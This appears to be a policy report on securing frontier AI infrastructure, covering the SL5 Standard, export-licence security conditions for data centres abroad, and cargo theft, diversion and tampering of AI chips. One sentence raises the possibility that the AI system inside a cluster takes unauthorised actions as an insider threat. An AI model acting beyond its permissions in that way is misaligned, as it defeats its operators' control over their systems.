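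An attacker might also secretly corrupt the training itself. In a 90-day run that saves a checkpoint every hour, an attacker who cuts the power on day 80 destroys up to an hour of training, and the developer also loses the time needed to restart. But if the attacker secretly alters the training data on day 30 and the developer discovers it on day 80, the developer must go back 50 days, which is possible only if it has kept a clean checkpoint from before the attack. Keeping one checkpoint a day would take about 90 terabytes for a 1-terabyte model. This storage would cost little compared with the run, but the later checkpoints would all be worth stealing.

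Theft and sabotage can call for different designs. Several distant sites would limit the damage from bombing, but each extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves. The SL5 Standard counts availability among its goals, but its limits on connections between enclaves push developers towards a single site. Thiergart and colleagues say that companies should choose which ICD 705 rules to apply according to whether they fear only theft or also sabotage. A company can't judge that well without intelligence that governments usually don't share.

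The AI system inside the cluster is also a possible threat because it might take unauthorised actions. The SL5 Standard treats this as a form of insider threat but leaves specific measures to later versions.

### What the experts would do first

Physical barriers cannot stop a missile, so governments may have to deter attacks by threatening consequences. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a group of experts recommends above all that the United States develop a strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging its AI assets.

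The strategy would have two parts. A detailed and largely secret policy would guide officials after an attack, and a shorter public statement would warn rivals to expect a response, such as sanctions. A foreign government may now reasonably conclude that it would face few consequences for attacking a private AI company. But a public warning also confirms that the sites are valuable, and perhaps that they are hard to defend. Gekker and colleagues recognise this problem, which is similar to the worry that designating a site marks it as a target.

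The ranking came from a fairly small group. The researchers began with five interviews, from 30 invitations, and drew up a list of 60 projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each would take, and the researchers counted existing work on it. They then calculated cost-effectiveness as follows:

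cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Before using the importance scores in this formula, the researchers converted scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. This gives top scores so much weight that a few enthusiastic people can give a project a high rank. If ten experts all score a project 4, its average is 10. If five score another project 5 and five score it 1, its average is 45, even though half the group gave it the lowest possible score.

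Deterrence ranked first for importance but is not among the ten most cost-effective projects. (Both summary tables put it first, although its section heading puts it tenth.) Security standards ranked seventh for cost-effectiveness and government-backed background checks for sensitive staff ranked tenth, but neither made the top ten for importance. The experts seem to have considered standards useful and relatively easy to work on, whereas they saw deterrence as vital but hard.

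Three of the paper's authors also had a commercial interest in the results. They work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI security, and the paper recommends more testing and auditing. They disclosed this, and RAND arranged an independent review that looked specifically for bias. Deterrence is one of the recommendations least likely to benefit Irregular, so the conflict of interest is a weak reason to doubt its place at the top.

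### Is SL5 worth the cost?

The most serious cost of SL5 may be lost sales. The standard's network has no public services, so a developer could not sell access to a protected model from inside it. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they think the most valuable use of such a model will soon be research inside the company. If they are wrong, a developer would spend heavily on a model that earns little.

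Site security also requires staff whom the company must vet and monitor. Suppose a large cluster needs six pairs of SenL-5 staff on duty at all times to carry out repairs and escort contractors. Filling those twelve posts would take about 50 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness.

Delay could cost more than either guards or shielding. At the $50 billion per gigawatt quoted for AI sites in the Gulf, a 300-megawatt campus would cost $15 billion. If it lost a fifth of its value each year as newer chips appeared, a six-month closure for building work would waste $1.5 billion, which is more than the largest budget the SL5 Standard assumes for an attacker. A company might avoid most of this loss by planning the shielding before construction.

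Researchers may resist as well. Many are used to trying out code whenever they like, and at SL5 they would have to wait for testing and approval before the code could run near the weights. Those in sensitive jobs would have to tell their employer about foreign friends and trips abroad. The best researchers can easily find other work, so a company that adopted these rules when its rivals did not might lose them to a less careful one. This is one of the better arguments for a legal requirement, which would bind every developer in the country, though not those abroad.

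The case for SL5 depends on how much worse a theft would be for the country than for the company. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, calls for a national effort to reach the top level because AI is becoming part of the American economy, defence and critical infrastructure. Nevo adds that AI models will increasingly help less well-funded attackers. If so, measures that stop a criminal gang today may not stop it in a few years.

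Even a company that spent the money might not reach SL5. The chips it needs don't yet exist, poisoned data can't be detected reliably, and private vetting may be inadequate. RAND notes that several American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite clearances, secure rooms and very large budgets.

It makes sense to separate preparing for SL5 from adopting it. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. For a developer that is building a new campus anyway, choosing a suitable site, leaving room for shielding and telling chipmakers what to design add little to the cost, and these steps are difficult to make up for later if skipped. Full adoption is much harder to justify for models with close competitors already on public sale, because a state that wants one has easier ways to get something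 similar.

Developers disclose little about which security level they meet. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company then met SL3. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. She stressed that this was her own estimate and "not publicly stated anywhere". If she is right, most developers could probably stop an opportunistic hacker but could not yet reliably stop a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee. They would also be at least two levels short of the standard that bears her name.

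## Export licences that set security conditions for AI data centres abroad

No regulator enforces the SL5 Standard, even in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The American government has more leverage over some data centres abroad, because it controls exports of the most advanced AI chips. For example, it can refuse to license chip exports to an operator in Abu Dhabi until the operator vets its guards, even though it cannot order the vetting directly.

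### The Data Center Validated End User programme

In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, created the Data Center Validated End User programme. An approved data centre could receive chips, and most other controlled equipment it needed, without a separate licence for each shipment (Federal Register, 2024).

An operator could apply for itself, or a prospective supplier could apply on its behalf. The site could be in any country where advanced chips needed a licence, except those under an American arms embargo, such as China. The operator's government also had to assure the Commerce and State departments that the technology would be safe and secure.

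The application covered much of the same ground as the British guidance of 2022, but officials would read the answers before deciding whether to allow the chips:

- On physical security, the applicant described the measures at each location that would house controlled chips, such as round-the-clock monitoring.
- On personnel, it supplied a security plan and its rules on which employees could enter the site or log in to its systems.
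- On customers, it listed current and potential ones unless the law prevented this, and explained how much computing power each use required. It also disclosed its own ties to armed forces and to organisations on American blacklists.
- On the supply chain, it set out how it would keep Chinese equipment and vendors out of the data centre.

A committee from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed each application and could ask for a site visit before deciding. If it approved, BIS sent the operator a letter listing the permitted items and any conditions, which officials tailored to the risks. The conditions might bar anyone working for a blacklisted organisation from the site, or limit the computing power the operator could sell to customers from certain countries. This flexibility made the standard hard to predict. For example, applicants had to describe their fences,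 but the rule set no minimum standard for them.

Once approved, the operator had to report to BIS every six months on which chips it held, when they had arrived, who had received them, how it was using them and who its customers were. It also had to let American officials review its records on site. Within the country, it could move chips only to another of its own approved locations, and it needed separate permission to send them abroad. BIS could revise, suspend or revoke all or part of the approval.

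### The AI Diffusion Rule, January to May 2025

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended chip licensing to the whole world and made the security conditions much more specific. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reproduces the part of the regulations that sets out these conditions.

Server areas were not allowed to have windows. Each site needed either a roving guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion detection system, with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the American government's security scheme for cloud services, and have an accredited assessor confirm this every year. They had to vet everyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government, armed forces or intelligence services. For chips in transit to the site, they needed a shipment security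 plan with a chain of custody and had to report any theft or tampering within 30 days.

The rule also limited how fast model weights could leave a site, much as the SL5 Standard later did. If an outsider could extract a controlled model's weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-defined interface. For a 1-terabyte model, this would have applied to any connection faster than about half a megabit per second, which includes almost any useful connection.

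Other conditions limited where operators could locate computing power. An operator with worldwide approval could put no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside a group made up of the United States and listed close allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. With a million identical chips, it could have installed up to 250,000 outside the group, including at most 70,000 in the UAE.

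None of these conditions took effect in practice. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), operators had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until 15 January 2026 to meet its baseline security requirements. On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, though the text stayed in the regulations until November 2026. These were the most detailed security conditions any government had attached to AI chips, but they produced no evidence of whether operators could meet them or whether they would have prevented theft.

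### What replaced it by December 2026

After May 2025, BIS went back to the older licensing system. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says this system required licences to export advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries wherever they operated. Individual licences or sales could still carry security conditions. For instance, a January 2026 rule on certain chip sales to China required the buyer to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register. The requirements for buyers also covered the physical security of the chips, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

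The main replacement, an interim rule on remote access, came into force on 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until January 2027. Remote access means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network. For example, a Chinese company that could not import chips might rent them in Malaysia instead.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of computing power used in American export rules. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each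 of ten unconnected data centres for separate projects, 7,000 in total, without any of the data centres crossing the threshold.

The rule also binds data centres after they receive the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs authorisation if it later starts providing the restricted access with chips it already has. Suppliers are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, and a refusal to supply information is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping. Operators that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

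Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. American-owned recipients in those countries are exempt, subject to monthly reports.

These duties mainly cover who uses the chips, whereas the Diffusion Rule also covered who could physically reach them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including the export classification for model weights. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the Data Center Validated End User programme was also removed. If so, the United States no longer has a general programme for examining the guards, staff and buildings of foreign data centres, although it can still set conditions on these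 in individual licences.

The new approach may also have a weaker legal basis. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently believing that it needed the legislation. A court might agree with BIS's earlier view. The government has much firmer legal authority to stop a physical shipment.

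### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE is the clearest case of a country negotiating for American chips. In May 2025 it agreed a framework on AI cooperation with the United States, and the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati AI company G42 would build. In November 2025 the Commerce Department said it had authorised exports to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if it met security and reporting requirements under BIS supervision.

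If each chip and its share of the server drew 2 kilowatts, 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts, less than 2 per cent of the campus's planned capacity. To fill the campus, G42 would have had to return for approval many times, giving American officials repeated chances to check that it was keeping its promises.

In July 2026, BIS gave up most of those chances. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out a list of recipients that no longer need licences for advanced chips:

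| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Yes | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | 6 April 2027 |
| The investment company MGX | No, but BIS intends to view applications favourably | Not applicable |
| Other Emirati companies | Only if BIS approves them | Not applicable |

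G42 and Core42 must become American companies or reapply to stay on the list after April. American ownership would give American courts and regulators more power over the companies, but it would not by itself make their data centres more secure.

The published list contains no standards for guards, vetting or reporting. BIS says it will judge new applicants on their compliance record and on American security interests. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the approval process "undefined". BIS's reasons for the change included the UAE's export controls, its help in the war with Iran and its investment in the United States. The UAE is the only country in its new group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes, according to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*.

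Being on the list does not override the separate rules on forbidden uses and users, including the November rule on remote access. G42 could therefore receive chips freely but should still need authorisation to rent a large number of them to a Chinese company.

The detailed conditions of the November 2025 licences are harder to establish, because American law generally keeps licensing information confidential and the Commerce Department's announcement did not specify them. Outsiders cannot tell whether G42 had to meet anything like the Diffusion Rule's standards, how often American officials visit, or what they have found. It is also unclear whether the conditions still apply. Under the 2024 programme, an operator's conditions lapsed once its items no longer needed a licence. If the same principle covers G42's licences, the July rule may have released the company from its security promises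 after about eight months.

Saudi Arabia did not get the same upgrade, so Humain should still need licences. Its exact conditions are as hard to see as G42's, but American officials have kept more power to enforce or change them. The United States therefore has more leverage, through licensing, over the country it trusts less. That makes sense for preventing diversion but less sense for securing the largest sites, since a burglar or spy may be just as interested in the Abu Dhabi campus.

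### Diversion, theft and drones

The successive rules have dealt with some threats much more thoroughly than others. The table covers their published terms:

| Threat | Programme of 2024 | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | UAE list, July 2026 | Remote access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion of chips | Inventory reports, site reviews | Chip counts for each site, custody in transit | Only named recipients exempt | Licences for five more countries |
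| Theft of weights | Officials review the operator's plans | Detailed standards | No published standard | No longer a separate export category |
| Remote use by restricted companies | Customer lists | Usage logs, limits on training | Other export rules still apply | Licence above the threshold |
| Drones and missiles | No specific measure | General threat analysis only | No specific measure | No specific measure |

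The Diffusion Rule came closest to covering air attack. It required operators to assess how an adversary could damage the site, and an honest assessment in the Gulf would have included Iranian drones. But the protective measures it listed guarded against intruders and thieves.

The July 2026 rule came four months after Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the UAE. It makes it easier for approved American companies to import security equipment, such as thermal imaging cameras, for their data centres. These cameras may help guards spot a drone but not stop it. *Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, gives more practical advice. It recommends protecting or relocating exposed cooling equipment and generators, and assessing regional stability before building abroad. BIS could make these measures licence conditions for sites within range of a likely attacker.

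Some measures against diversion would make recovery from an attack harder. If drones destroyed the cooling at an approved site but left 20,000 chips intact, the safest course might be to fly the chips to another country. Under the 2024 programme, the operator would have needed separate permission to do this, and the Diffusion Rule required 60 days' notice before some operators moved chips between countries. Officials have good reason to be careful, since an operator could report chips as destroyed and then sell them. But they could agree evacuation sites in advance, so that an operator would only have to report the serial numbers before moving the chips.

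### Leverage and its limits

The main argument for licence conditions is that an AI company that ignores them can lose access to advanced chips, which may put it out of business. A data centre company could disregard Britain's 2022 guidance and carry on as before. Licence conditions also provide leverage for longer than the British Data Centre Covenant does, because chips age quickly and an operator that wants to stay competitive has to keep buying new ones.

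The threat of revocation is strongest before delivery, because installed chips still work after BIS revokes an approval, and an operator that expects no further deliveries has less reason to obey. BIS can also revoke approvals for political reasons. In 2025 it withdrew an older form of validated end user status from foreign-owned chip plants in China and gave them 120 days to obtain ordinary licences. BIS called the programme a loophole and said the change would put the plants "on par with their competitors", so the withdrawal was not a punishment for poor security. An operator that could lose its approval even if it complies will be less willing to spend heavily on meeting the conditions.

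Security conditions on export licences work only while American chips are much better than the alternatives. Suppose the conditions add $1 billion to the cost of a $50 billion site. The operator will accept them if using the best Chinese chips would cost it $3 billion in extra electricity and lost performance. If those chips improve until the difference is only $500 million, the operator will do better to refuse the conditions, and the United States will have no say over the site's guards or customers. Strict conditions could also speed up that improvement by giving Chinese chipmakers more buyers. The Diffusion Rule drew protests from industry and from American partners before its first deadline, which suggests that buyers will tolerate only so much, even while American chips lead.

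Inspection is a more immediate problem. BIS expected the 2024 rule to produce only ten applications, but each approved operator would have sent two reports a year that someone had to check. At one chip a minute, an inspector would need almost 15 working weeks to examine 35,000 chips.

Sampling makes the counting manageable. If 5 per cent of the chips were missing, a random check of 60 serial numbers would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it and would take about an hour. If only 0.5 per cent were missing, or 175 chips, the inspector would need to check about 600 for the same chance. Electricity records could provide another test, and Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. BIS has made remote access its priority, which means checking customers, and they are much harder to check than chips. If a Chinese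 company rents computing power through a subsidiary in a third country, no chips are missing, and an inspector may need weeks of work on company registers to find out who owns the subsidiary.

Host countries have their own objections. Under the 2024 programme, a foreign government had to vouch for a private company, and the company had to give American officials its customer list, which might include that government's ministries. The Diffusion Rule would have required extra vetting for anyone who had worked for a company based in China, which could include many experienced engineers in Singapore or Malaysia. Singapore's operators will soon need a local security licence too. Under the November rule, they must also get an American licence for chips that an American-owned competitor nearby can import without one.

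These demands are harder to defend because the United States doesn't require even background checks for everyone with access to its own AI data centres. The government could reasonably reply that chips are more likely to be diverted to China from Malaysia than from an American site, but that doesn't explain why model weights need less protection from spies at home. A host state in the Gulf could also ask for something in return for accepting foreign inspectors. Under the 2024 programme, host governments gave assurances to Washington but received none. An American promise to share warnings of an attack, or to help replace the interceptors used to defend the site, would address the threat that has actually put Gulf data centres out of action.

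## Advanced chips in transit: theft, diversion and custody

Half a dozen companies may hold a shipment of advanced chips before it reaches the destination named on its export licence. Thieves can steal the chips, a dishonest buyer can send them to another country, and a spy can alter them before anyone switches them on. Each threat needs a different defence.

### From factory to data centre

Building a server with eight Nvidia chips and delivering it to a data centre in Texas, for example, involves several companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the processors and joins each one to stacks of fast memory, a step called packaging. A contract manufacturer, perhaps also in Taiwan, builds the finished chips into a server. A freight forwarder, which arranges transport for other companies, then books a flight. After customs clearance, the server may wait in a warehouse until a lorry takes it to the data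 centre, where engineers install it.

| Step | Who holds the hardware | Who usually bears a loss | Who sets security rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication and packaging | Chip factory | Factory or chip designer, depending on the contract | Mostly the chip designer, by contract |
| Server assembly | Contract manufacturer | Manufacturer or whoever supplied the chips | Chip designer and buyer, by contract |
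| Air freight | Forwarder, then airline | Seller or buyer, with a small claim on the airline | Aviation authorities, mainly against bombs |
| Customs and warehousing | Warehouse company | Seller or buyer, with a claim on the warehouse | Customs, mainly against smuggling and unpaid duty |
| Trucking | Carrier or its subcontractor | Seller or buyer, with a claim on the carrier | Usually only the contract and the insurer |
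| Installation | Data centre operator | Operator or its tenant | Data centre laws and any export licence conditions |

The sales contract sets when the risk of loss passes from seller to buyer. A theft in Nevada is the seller's loss if the seller promised delivery to the buyer's door, but the buyer's if the buyer took on the risk at the airport in Taipei.

Whoever bears the loss can recover little from the airline. The Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air transport, limits an airline's liability for lost cargo to 26 special drawing rights a kilogram, unless the sender declares a higher value and pays extra. (The special drawing right is an International Monetary Fund unit worth about $1.40.) The limit for a server that weighs 200 kilograms in its box is about $7,300. Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* puts the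 American price of one Nvidia DGX B300 server at roughly $550,000, so the airline would owe about 1.3 per cent of that. American road carriers often insure a load for only $100,000. Owners therefore need their own insurance, and the insurer's conditions may be the strictest security rules on the journey.

The server may travel again after installation. An operator that moves it to another site has to arrange transport without the help of the manufacturer's security staff. If a chip fails, a repair company may hold it for weeks while the owner still bears the risk. At the end of its life, the server usually goes to a reseller or recycler. American export rules still cover used chips and many transfers within a foreign country, but they concern who receives a chip and include little about how to secure it in transit.

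Old hardware still needs careful handling. Tom's Hardware reports that five-year-old servers with Nvidia's A100 chips have tripled in price on the Chinese black market. A retired server's drives may also hold model weights, so the operator should wipe or destroy the drives before the server leaves the building.

### Ordinary freight in the eyes of the law

No state appears to designate shipments of AI chips as critical infrastructure. Several designate transport as a critical infrastructure sector, and Australia's law covers freight companies that matter to the national movement of goods. Those rules protect a country's ability to move freight in general, and they give AI servers the same status as ordinary cargo.

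Officials would struggle to designate a shipment the way they designate a power station, because the shipment may exist for only two weeks. They would instead need a standing rule for a class of goods, such as any load above a certain value or amount of computing power.

### What one truckload is worth

A standard 53-foot American trailer holds 26 unstacked pallets in two rows. With one DGX B300 on each pallet, the load is worth 26 × $550,000, or $14.3 million. At 200 kilograms each, the servers weigh 5.2 tonnes, about a quarter of what the trailer can carry, so floor space limits the load.

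Loose chips and memory are worth more per pallet. Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California* describes a shipment worth $1.9 million a pallet. At that rate, a full trailer would hold $49.4 million of goods. Some of the largest reported thefts fall between these figures. Techstrong IT, citing the Washington Post, reports that a man posing as the assigned driver collected a trailer from Salt Lake City with 40 server racks and more than 100,000 memory modules, worth about $31 million.

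Stolen goods normally sell at a steep discount, but export controls have made stolen AI hardware sell at a premium. A DGX B300 sells for more than $1.1 million in China, so the $14.3 million load could fetch over $28 million there. The owner stands to lose only $14.3 million, and so has less reason to spend money protecting the load than a thief has to spend money stealing it.

### Cargo theft

Thefts of computing equipment have grown larger since 2024:

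- In December 2024, thieves took more than $7 million of Nvidia chips from a California warehouse within a day of their planned delivery to the server maker Supermicro, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy*.
- In July 2025, thieves in Reno, Nevada, drove off with a trailer holding about $15 million of AMD chips and Apple products, much of it meant for shops.
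- In June 2026, two trailers carrying $13 million of server equipment and $10 million of rack components disappeared in California.
- Another theft in Reno in 2026 cost $38 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*.

The last of these articles cites an NBC report that thieves had stolen more than $100 million of data centre equipment in transit since June 2026.

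General cargo theft statistics show the same shift towards valuable loads. Verisk, which supplies data to insurers, counts thefts across the United States and Canada. Its *Cargo theft losses surge to estimated $725 million in 2025* (2026) reports a 60 per cent rise in losses over 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, incidents fell 26 per cent from a year earlier to 677, while losses more than doubled to $304.6 million, according to Verisk's *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026). Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026) reports that over the first nine months of the year, incidents fell 25 per cent and the average value of stolen goods rose 72 per cent. These totals include metals and other goods, so they don't show how much of the rise is due to AI. They may also be far too low. Fortune (2026) cites an American Transportation Research Institute estimate of up to $6.6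 billion a year for the United States.

Many of the documented thefts happened while the goods were standing still or changing hands. HotHardware's *$15M Truckload Of Apple Products And AMD Chips Stolen In Brazen Heist* reports that Ceva, one of the world's largest logistics companies, passed the load in the first Reno trailer to a small local carrier. The trailer arrived after closing time and stood overnight on a lot with no fence or guards, and nobody noticed the theft until a manager came to work. In Brazil, two pallets of Nvidia graphics cards vanished from an airport warehouse the day after clearing customs, and police suspected three airport workers.

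Escorts do not always prevent theft. In the two California thefts of June 2026, cars hit the escort vehicles and the lorries kept going. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* says that off-duty police officers were escorting one of the loads, and that the tracking app for the other showed a false location. WIRED investigated what seem to be the same thefts and could not confirm them with five law enforcement agencies, though two freight security specialists did confirm them. Investigators believe the drivers were complicit. If so, the owners had paid for protection against outsiders but had given the loads to drivers who were involved in the theft.

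The destination of stolen AI hardware is uncertain. Scott Cornell, who chairs the American branch of a cargo security industry body, estimates that six or seven in ten stolen shipments of all kinds go overseas. Investigators have also detected stolen components transmitting their location from abroad. But the destinations of most stolen loads are not public, and black-market prices are only indirect evidence that thieves supply China.

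### Diversion to unlicensed users

Diversion often begins with an ordinary sale to a company that gives a false destination for the chips. Smugglers who can buy chips this way do not need to steal them, and the diversion can succeed even if every carrier does its job properly. The American prosecutions of 2025 and 2026 suggest that diversion moves far more chips than theft does.

In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending 400 A100 chips to China and attempting to send more advanced ones. The following month, the Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. A Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty.

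In March 2026, prosecutors in New York announced a much larger case. They charged three people linked to an American server maker and alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, of which at least $510 million had gone to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. If the allegation is correct, the servers sent to China in those weeks were worth about five times as much as the hardware taken in all the thefts NBC counted from June 2026.

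Prosecutors see only the cases that investigators find. The government has also tried to track chips directly. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips they thought likely to reach China. Its sources said some trackers were in the packaging and others were inside the servers, including Dell and Supermicro servers. Some Chinese resellers already knew to look for them. Trackers can therefore provide evidence against careless smugglers, but officials cannot rely on them to find every diverted shipment.

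### Tampering before installation

An attacker who wants to spy on or sabotage a data centre might alter a server on its way there and let the delivery arrive on time. They could replace a component, add one, or change the server's firmware. Neither the owner nor the insurer would see a loss.

There is no well-documented public case of a foreign state doing this to AI servers, but intelligence agencies have done it to other equipment. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described American agents intercepting network routers in transit, fitting them with surveillance devices and sending them on. If American officials can put trackers like those of 2025 inside servers without the buyers noticing, a hostile intelligence service with access to the same warehouse may be able to plant its own devices.

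Tampering matters most for a frontier training cluster, where one altered server could give an attacker access to the model weights. It is less of a concern when a load is stolen, because thieves usually only want to sell working chips.

### Warehouse and truck standards

The main security standards for this freight come from industry. The Transported Asset Protection Association (TAPA), which technology companies helped start in the late 1990s, grades warehouses from A to C and trucking from 1 to 3, with A and 1 the strictest. The warehouse standard covers perimeters, cameras, alarms, access control and staff checks. The trucking standard covers locks, hard-sided trailers, tracking, driver training and planned routes. Independent auditors certify the higher grades, and companies can certify themselves at the lowest.

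A carrier follows these standards only if it chooses to or if a customer requires it. Verisk noted that shipments worth several million dollars routinely travel as conventional freight with no special security. A contract requiring certified premises at every stop, including subcontractors' lots, would probably have ruled out the unfenced lot in the first Reno theft. Such a contract would have offered less protection against a dishonest driver, and Cornell has called for more thorough driver checks.

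Good security costs little compared with the value of the loads. If an escort and a second driver cost $10,000 for a trip carrying $14.3 million of servers, they pay for themselves by cutting the chance of losing the load by 0.07 percentage points, which means preventing one loss in about 1,400 trips.

### Custody records and seals

A numbered seal on the trailer door supports the chain of custody. The sender records the number, and the next company checks that the seal is intact and the number matches before signing for the shipment. Checking the seal at each handover narrows down when someone opened the door, though a cheap seal will not keep a thief out. Tamper-evident packaging allows the same check on a single server.

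The custody record is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Verisk warns that fraud can happen when the owner offers a load to carriers, when a driver collects it, or after an honest carrier has set off. In the last case, a criminal with access to a real company's account may change the delivery address. The carrier should confirm any change with a person it already knows, using contact details that did not arrive with the request.

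Trackers help recover stolen cargo. Kundu reports in *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware* that in June 2026 a tracker inside a stolen trailer led investigators to a truck yard near Chicago, even though someone had changed the number plate. There they found a second stolen trailer with about $1 million of data centre equipment.

At the site entrance, staff should check the seal and count the servers against the shipping record before accepting them. But a count would not reveal a swap. In the New York case, prosecutors alleged that the conspirators had shown inspectors non-working replicas in place of servers that had gone to China.

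A hardware identity check is much harder to fool with a replica. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret number, called a private key, that should never leave it. An inspector sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A replica without the key cannot produce a valid signature. The check proves that the chip is genuine, but it cannot rule out that someone has added another component to the server, so buyers of sensitive equipment still need to open and examine some of what they receive.

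### Locating a chip by signal delay

Signed answers can also show roughly where a chip is. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a trusted server sends a message and gets the chip's answer after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually much closer.

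A fast answer proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. The distance limit also has to be small enough to tell neighbouring countries apart. Guangzhou in China is about 800 kilometres from Hanoi, so a 10-millisecond answer to a server in Hanoi could come from Vietnam or China. If the trusted server is in the same city as the data centre and gets its answer in 1 millisecond, the chip is within 100 kilometres.

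Timing a chip's reply to a signal can show the maximum distance it could be from the sender, because the signal can't travel faster than light. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify theft of the chip's private key as the main weakness, since anyone with the key could answer in the chip's place from somewhere else. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering before such checks can be relied on. Physical inspection could start immediately, but the host has to let inspectors in.

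Signal delay also provides no information about a chip in a crate, because the chip has to be powered and connected. During transit, investigators can notice only that the chip has not reported. If a chip left the factory in March and has not reported from its licensed site by June, someone should ask why. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a building without power, so a missing report alone does not establish that the chip was stolen or diverted.

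On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software for location checks. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that reads server data without changing it and sends it to an Nvidia service. The program works with Nvidia's three latest chip generations, the newest two of which support cryptographic identity checks. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system also uses signal delay to assess location.

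Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 chips. One 300-megawatt campus would hold about 150,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each, so the software covers a small part of the world's supply. The A100s that have tripled in price in China are too old for the software. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which generations it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

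### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make location checks a legal requirement. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version (FDD Action (2026)). The text that the House Select Committee on China published would have given the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It also covered re-export and transfers within a foreign country, so it would have applied to some used chips.

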